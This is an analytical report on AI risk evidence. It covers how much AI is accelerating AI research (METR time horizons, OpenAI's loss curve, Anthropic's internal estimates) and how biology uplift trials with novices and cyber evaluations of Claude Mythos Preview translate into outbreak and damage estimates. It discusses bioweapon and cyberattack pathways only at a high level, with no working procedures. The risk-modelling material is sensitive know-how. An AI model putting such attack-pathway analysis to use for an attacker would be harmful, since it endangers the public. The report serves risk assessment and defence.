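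Horizons measured on companies' own work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, or from differences in how the companies define a task and a success. The gap is still too large to ignore when using a benchmark horizon to make forecasts about a research department.

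### A flatter curve for office work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied ordinary work instead of software tests. They had 41 language models attempt 12,078 examples of text-based tasks from across the US economy. Workers with experience of each job then made over 60,000 judgments of whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that were ten times as long. In roughly half of the occupation groups, the researchers found no reliable link between task length and success.

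On a curve this flat, a small improvement in success rate lengthens the time horizon a lot. Raising success on every task by about two percentage points doubles the horizon, and raising it by 6.6 points makes the horizon ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest rate. Yet success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. A manager would see models improve steadily at most tasks rather than suddenly become able to do long ones.

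The study doesn't overturn METR's finding that success on software tasks falls steeply with length, because a five-hour report may be long without containing many steps that depend on each other. Some of the flatness could also come from using workers' estimates of how long tasks take, since random errors in those estimates make any link with length look weaker. The study also included only tasks that an AI model had rated as suitable for AI help, so its success rates can't be read as shares of whole jobs. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to apply a software time horizon to other occupations.

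### Pretraining loss

A more direct way to measure the pace of AI research is to look at what it produces. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss on text it hasn't seen is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Unlike a count of code, loss doesn't improve when researchers write a thousand useless lines, and any bottleneck in the company has already had its effect by the time a model is finished.

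In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposing the measure as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

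This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but the loss record alone isn't enough to identify the cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, offers an explanation in which AI plays little part: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the fast decline in loss is partly delayed progress and should slow once the company has caught up. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the decline should continue after these one-off gains run out.

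Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of that progress.

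Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes based on capability tests did not rise faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. METR researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which loss doesn't capture. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, or that researchers are working that much faster.

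### How much of a doubling is due to AI

Capability scores cover all stages of training. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

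The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The estimate covers a whole company's research, so it needs no assumption about how code turns into progress, but it still measures progress on benchmarks. The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opens with the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly, and mentions well-specified tasks only later.

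METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.77 from Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas. Both figures are so uncertain that their agreement is only weak evidence for either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

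A serious rival explanation for Anthropic's single doubling is the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible. Most people credit that change to this training, and Anthropic could have made the same improvement a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities coincided with reasoning models and was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes such training easier. A second doubling at Anthropic would be much harder to explain this way.

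If AI did cause most of the doubling, computing power is a weaker bottleneck than some economists have supposed, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. For example, under the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have had to make researchers about eleven times as productive to double the pace, which is possible but far above Kwa's estimates.

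Anthropic's position has moved since April. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the document's private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed it.

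Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who are cautious about moving from tasks to whole research programmes can still underestimate the effect.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to directly measure AI's role in its research. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who made the important decisions.

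This measure shows AI's contribution much more directly than a loss curve does, but it doesn't measure the pace of research. If people lead as much research as before, Claude's 26% is extra and the total has grown by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If Claude has only taken over projects that people would otherwise have led, the total hasn't grown. Claude may also speed up the other 74%, in which case its share understates its effect.

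Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend is steep enough to take seriously, but companies probably give AI the easiest projects first. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. If those parts limit progress, Claude's share could rise from 26% to 80% with little change in the pace of research, and automating the last 20% could then increase that pace greatly.

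## From biology uplift trials to the risk of an outbreak

Estimates of the chance that somebody uses AI to start an epidemic are harder to check than forecasts of the pace of AI research, which can be compared with new models within a year or two. Even the most worried forecasters expect most years to pass without such an epidemic, so their estimates may never be tested. Much of the evidence on this risk therefore comes from studies of smaller questions, such as whether people who have never worked in a laboratory get further with a chatbot than with a search engine.

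### From an attempt to an outbreak

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

$$N \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times h$$

$N$ is the number of attempts a year, and $h$ is the average harm from a successful attack. Each $p$ is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier stages also passes this one. AI's contribution is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all types of attack.

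The table applies this to a biological attack.

| Quantity | How AI might change it | Does a laboratory trial of novices measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | More people may believe they could succeed | No |
| Chance of making a workable plan | Better information | No, the researchers set the tasks |
| Chance of getting materials and a place to work | Advice on what is needed | No, the researchers supply both |
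| Chance of completing the laboratory work | Instructions and troubleshooting | Partly |
| Chance of producing and releasing the agent | Further technical advice | No |
| Harm from a success, after countermeasures | A worse pathogen, or a faster vaccine | No |

In the formula, a fourfold improvement at any one stage makes successful attacks four times as common. But each $p$ applies only to the people who reach that stage, and AI can change which people reach it. Suppose 100 people a year try, 20 of them get past planning, and 2 of those 20 manage the laboratory work. With AI, 80 get past planning. If the extra 60 are as good in the laboratory as the first 20, 8 people will succeed there instead of 2. If AI wrote the extra 60 people's plans and none of them can do the laboratory work, the number stays at 2. A study that measured only planning would find the same fourfold uplift in both cases.

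Small gains at each stage can also combine into a large one. If AI makes people 1.4 times as likely to pass each of four stages, successful attacks become about 3.8 times as common (1.4⁴). A trial of ordinary size would probably be too small to detect a 1.4-fold gain at any single stage.

Anterola and colleagues work out illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

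### Novices at a computer

The largest measured gains are on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight biosecurity-relevant benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models from mid-2025. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

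The paper describes this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) repeats the 4.16 figure. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong, and at 17%, one for every five wrong. The odds therefore rose about fourfold, while accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The two measures differ more when people start from a higher score. An odds ratio of 4.16 would take somebody from 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

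On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The novice scores come from only ten people without a science background, who took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants did long coding and design tasks.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so novices could probably gain more as they learn to use the tools. On the one set of tests where AI brought no gain, both groups had received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI might otherwise have helped. If so, some of the uplift on other tests would disappear for anyone who already had the right sources.

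### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet and leading AI models with some safeguards switched off, and the other half to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, which resembled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

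The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
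| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 succeeded without it. The success rate with AI divided by the rate without it (the risk ratio) is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI, that interval corresponds to success rates with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

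Hong and colleagues had planned their trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%. The rates they found were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The headlines of the two studies differ more than their data do. Converted roughly into odds, the laboratory trial's interval ends at about 3 and the computer study's begins at 2.63, so the two overlap. Still, the best estimates are far apart, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from studies this different. The computer study counted correct answers, while the laboratory trial counted people who finished a long series of practical tasks.

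Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% chance that the effect is positive. Because they ran this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

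People with AI also got further through the tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The result for the 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. If more people in one group start a task, more of them will probably reach each later step.

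The task rates also show why each $p$ in the formula has to apply only to people who passed the earlier stages. Multiplying the three core rates for the internet-only group (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12) gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed with the cells before trying to produce a virus. The rest is probably because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. Multiplying average success rates from separate trials could therefore badly underestimate how many people complete a whole chain.

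An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US found a larger difference in a much smaller group. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

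The pilot is more useful for its observations. In an early version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak frequently told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people, because few will ever be large enough for statistical tests.

### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

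Many people first attributed Active Site's result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task.

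Of the participants in the AI group, 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 41% at the practical step. In the original records, 56 participants appeared to have chosen the right materials, which put the rate at only 21% and made the practical work look like the main difficulty. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and later used the wrong ones.

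Novices could choose their approach entirely on a computer, and the models of 2025 often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who did choose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory. Finding out how novices do with current models would take a new trial, and better advice on one task would not necessarily improve results on the others.

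### Forecasts of the trial and of an outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to quantify the link between this trial and the risk of an outbreak, which researchers rarely do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. They asked them to predict those results and to estimate the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

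| Group | Predicted success with AI | Predicted success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

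Some reduction was reasonable, because the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and the top of the trial's interval was 17%. But the second answers also reflect three months of other news and the influence of the other forecasters, so the whole change can't be attributed to the trial.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the chance of an outbreak was 0.3% if AI made no difference, 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

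Forecasters expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to raise the outbreak risk about 2.3-fold. Their median forecasts are consistent with a third of the risk rising in proportion to novices' success and the rest staying the same, since 2/3 + 5/3 is 2.33. The same split predicts a fourfold increase in risk for a tenfold gain, close to the 4.3-fold increase in the forecasts. Nobody asked the forecasters to reason this way, but the split is roughly what one would expect if much of the risk comes from accidents, which the survey's definition includes, and from people who don't need the help a novice does.

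The survey can help a funder decide whether another trial is worth its cost, because it is good evidence of how much weight informed people give to a trial like this. But it is poor evidence of the actual chance of an outbreak. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and a 2028 without an outbreak would be almost equally consistent with every figure in it. The forecasters had also just misjudged the trial, which was much easier to predict. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave lower outbreak risks, 0.18% at first and 0.10% later, but skill at predicting laboratory results may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

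They may also underestimate the pace of change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### High scores as proof of danger

A model's high score on virology questions does not show that its users have a virologist's abilities. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in Active Site's trial, 95% of participants in the AI group, who had o3 and similar models, failed to complete the core tasks.

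Zhang and colleagues make a more careful version of this inference. They write that their results imply AI may be substantially lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. But their participants never handled laboratory equipment, and the researchers call the effect in physical laboratories "an urgent open question". Scale AI, a company that helped run the study, goes further in its publicity. It suggests that AI can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours, but a biology degree includes a lot of practical work that these tests left out.

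The same step occurs in work on international security. As part of its case that AI raises the risk of conflict, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND study, which found that AI models can guide users through technical processes needed for biological weapons. Accurate guidance is a cause for concern, but it is evidence only about the instructions. The formula also includes the share of people who could follow them and the number who would try. The paper does mention that a 2024 RAND study found no significant improvement in attack planning, and that the two studies measured different things.

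A high score still has some value as a warning. A model that gives bad advice can't help much, and a good score removes that reason for reassurance. High scores will also matter more if machines take over the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. Somebody with access to such a robot would need less of the skill that Active Site's novices lacked.

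### A null result as proof of safety

The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference", and then as "no danger". Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that laboratory trials find tacit knowledge and physical execution to be substantial barriers. Most novices in Active Site's trial did fail, but the trial wasn't designed to find out why. The later reanalysis traced many failures to bad advice from AI, and that barrier may disappear with the next model.

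Even a precise estimate of zero uplift would leave most of the formula unmeasured. AI might increase the number of attempts by making people more confident. In the computer study, novices with AI were more confident than those without it, and both groups were overconfident. More attempts could produce more successes even if nobody's chance of success improved, though they would also give the police more failed plots to discover. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also pointed out that a null result on one pathway doesn't rule out risk from the others.

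The success rate without AI deserves as much attention as the ratio. About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher, but with a laboratory and materials provided. Hong and colleagues note that some tasks were simplified and that participants never combined them into one project. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many could make a dangerous virus. But if a few per cent of novices are already capable without AI, the other barriers matter a great deal.

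*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection because people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks. It cites the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the school students who compete in biological engineering. Most of those people had teachers, though. Active Site's results support the argument for one task, since over half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, but more than 80% failed at the other two core tasks.

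Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case. It tested average novices with models from mid-2025, which are far behind those available now. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for those novices and models, but much weaker evidence about the effect for a determined person in late 2026.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think trials like this test the wrong people. Experts can ask better questions and notice when AI is wrong, so a new capability will probably help them long before it helps novices. By the time a trial finds clear uplift among novices, more skilled people may have been benefiting for years. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

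The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic, whatever their training. A country with 300 million novices and 300,000 relevant experts would then have, on average, about 300 novices and 0.3 experts who want to cause one. Experts would be the greater danger only if each was more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as a novice. That might well be true without AI, but it becomes less likely if AI helps novices catch up.

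This calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that experts and novices are equally likely to want an epidemic and that both work alone. Chan and colleagues point out that organised groups can pool their skills, insiders can bypass security checks, and states already have expertise but could use even a small improvement on a large scale. They also expect people with some university biology to gain more than complete novices. A null result for novices therefore doesn't settle the risk from anyone else, and a trial of experts would probably give earlier warning. Novices still need testing, because their results indicate whether the pool of capable people is growing.

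The evidence on experts is mostly about written plans, and the two laboratory trials used only novices. In tests of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that plans by people with PhD-level biology training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. There were 33 participants, and graders judged none of the plans fully workable. An earlier OpenAI study of 100 people, described by Chan and colleagues, found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4.

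### Uplift results in developers' decisions

AI companies already use uplift results to decide how strictly to protect a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift among novices planning to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, sometimes only eight to ten people.

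A small trial can be enough for a company to choose safeguards. The company can ask whether it has good grounds to rule out a serious increase in the chance of an outbreak, and take precautions if it doesn't, without estimating that chance. But stricter safeguards adopted for this reason are not evidence that the risk has risen by any particular amount.

Developers also rely on tests without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that OpenAI reported in November 2026, in which its new model had to do laboratory work in a simulation. Such a test is much quicker than an eight-week trial with 153 people, so it can keep up with new models, but it can't establish whether a novice would manage the same work by hand.

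The thresholds that trigger safeguards are often vague about numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if a malicious non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent with its help. The threshold includes no probability. In Active Site's trial, four people completed the harmless core tasks with AI's help and five did so without it. The four successes would be enough to show that a novice "can" do the tasks with AI's help, and a company that counted only those would conclude that the model had made novices capable. Comparing them with the five successes without AI gives no evidence that it had.

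## From cyber capability tests to real-world damage

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so forecasters of cyber damage have far more past cases to use than forecasters of epidemics. But a hacking test measures only what an AI system can do to the target the testers provide. Damage also depends on how many people want to attack, what they are after, how strong their targets' defences are, how soon anyone notices the attack and how quickly the owners fix the flaw that let the attackers in.

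### What the tests measure

In a cyber evaluation, an AI model may have to find a software flaw, build an exploit (a working way to misuse a flaw), or carry out a whole simulated attack on a network. An attacker has to both find and exploit a flaw, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out, and AI can improve at one faster than the other.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, so AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all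 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

Anterola and colleagues report 6 completions out of 10 in a later evaluation. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 26% to 88%, so the result may not reflect any real improvement. They also point out that models do better on this network with more computing power, with no sign yet of a limit. A well-funded attacker might therefore get better results from a model than the testers did.

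The simulated network had no active defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A real security team might have stopped the model early. But the test didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so its noisy behaviour is poor evidence of how easily defenders would catch it.

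Failures in these tests can also mislead. Mythos Preview at first couldn't complete AISI's second simulation, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't really measure its ability on the industrial part. By June, it had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than to the public, so that they could find and fix their flaws first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members of this programme in June. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains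 that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for restricting its release.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks.

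AISI's own trend is similar. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7 months, and that both models then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

On the old trend, AI would have reached the same level around November 2026, so the lead gave defenders about seven months less to prepare. How much damage that causes depends on what they would have done with the time.

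The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so these organisations were searching much harder. If a company spends ten times as much on searching and finds 3.6 times as many flaws, an older model with the same budget might have found them too.

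Mythos Preview's results differed sharply between two well-known software projects. Mozilla used it to find 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what the AI reports.

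In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The curl result supports him, but the evidence as a whole is too mixed to justify a flat denial. Settling the question would require testing old and new models on the same code with the same budget. Even if he is right about finding flaws, Mythos still leads in building exploits.

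### Finding a flaw and getting it fixed

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws. Once a software's owner finds and repairs a flaw, criminals can no longer use it, so better flaw-finding could reduce total damage. But people still have to write, publish and install the repair, and AI has so far sped up these steps less than it has sped up finding flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and used by many companies. The table shows what happened to the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious.

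| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without a full check, because maintainers had asked it to. The known repairs amount to about 1% of the suspected flaws and 14% of those reported. Anthropic expected many more to follow, since the usual deadline is 90 days, and thought it was probably missing some repairs that nobody had announced. It also acknowledged that maintainers' time is a bottleneck. Many are volunteers, a serious flaw takes them two weeks on average to repair, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

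Schneier finds the low number of repairs suspicious and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Publishing the details before users are safe would help attackers, but without them outsiders can't check the totals. Garrity (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic didn't update its public list of reported flaws until the programme was nearly five months old.

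A software patch protects only the people who install it, and it gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. A 2023 UK government report found that criminals often had a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, while one device in ten might still be unpatched after four months.

Suppose that half of the systems still at risk install the repair every $h$ days, and that attackers need $d$ days after its release to build an exploit. The average system is then open to attack for

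$$\frac{h}{\ln 2}\times 2^{-d/h}\ \text{days}$$

| Days attackers need ($d$) | Days for half the remaining systems to install ($h$) | Average days open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

If AI cuts the attackers' time from 30 days to one and defenders don't change, exposure rises more than sevenfold. If defenders repair half the remaining systems each day, exposure is lower than before AI. The last three rows are all compatible with the same score on an exploit benchmark.

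Experts disagree about whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?* describes a growing view that AI may help defenders more. Both views could be right at different times. Anthropic expects software to end up much safer, but only after a risky period in which AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

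### From benchmark scores to expected losses

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) noted that no existing cyber benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried to supply that link with nine risk models. The project came mainly from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists it among the few published methods.

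Their most detailed example covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies, steal and lock their data, and demand payment. Without AI, the expected loss is

$$10 \text{ gangs} \times 200 \text{ attempts a year} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m a year}$$

The 0.064 is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It is the product of the chances of passing each of nine steps. Each chance is between 50% and 90% for attackers who have passed the previous step.

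| Input | Best guess | 5th to 95th percentile | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | A rough count of criminal groups, multiplied by several assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A judgement between three rough calculations |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Given only for each step | Judgement, informed by industry reports |
| Loss per success | $0.8m | $0.3m to $1.5m for recovery costs alone | Mostly surveys of companies and reports on ransom payments |

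Only the loss per success is close to a measurement. The other inputs aren't fully independent of each other, because two of the three calculations for the number of attempts assumed a success rate of about 10%.

Murray and colleagues checked their result against outside data. If all such criminals earned as much as these gangs, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, and the actual figure for 2024 was $813 million. That is reassuring about the product of the factors but not about each factor, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total.

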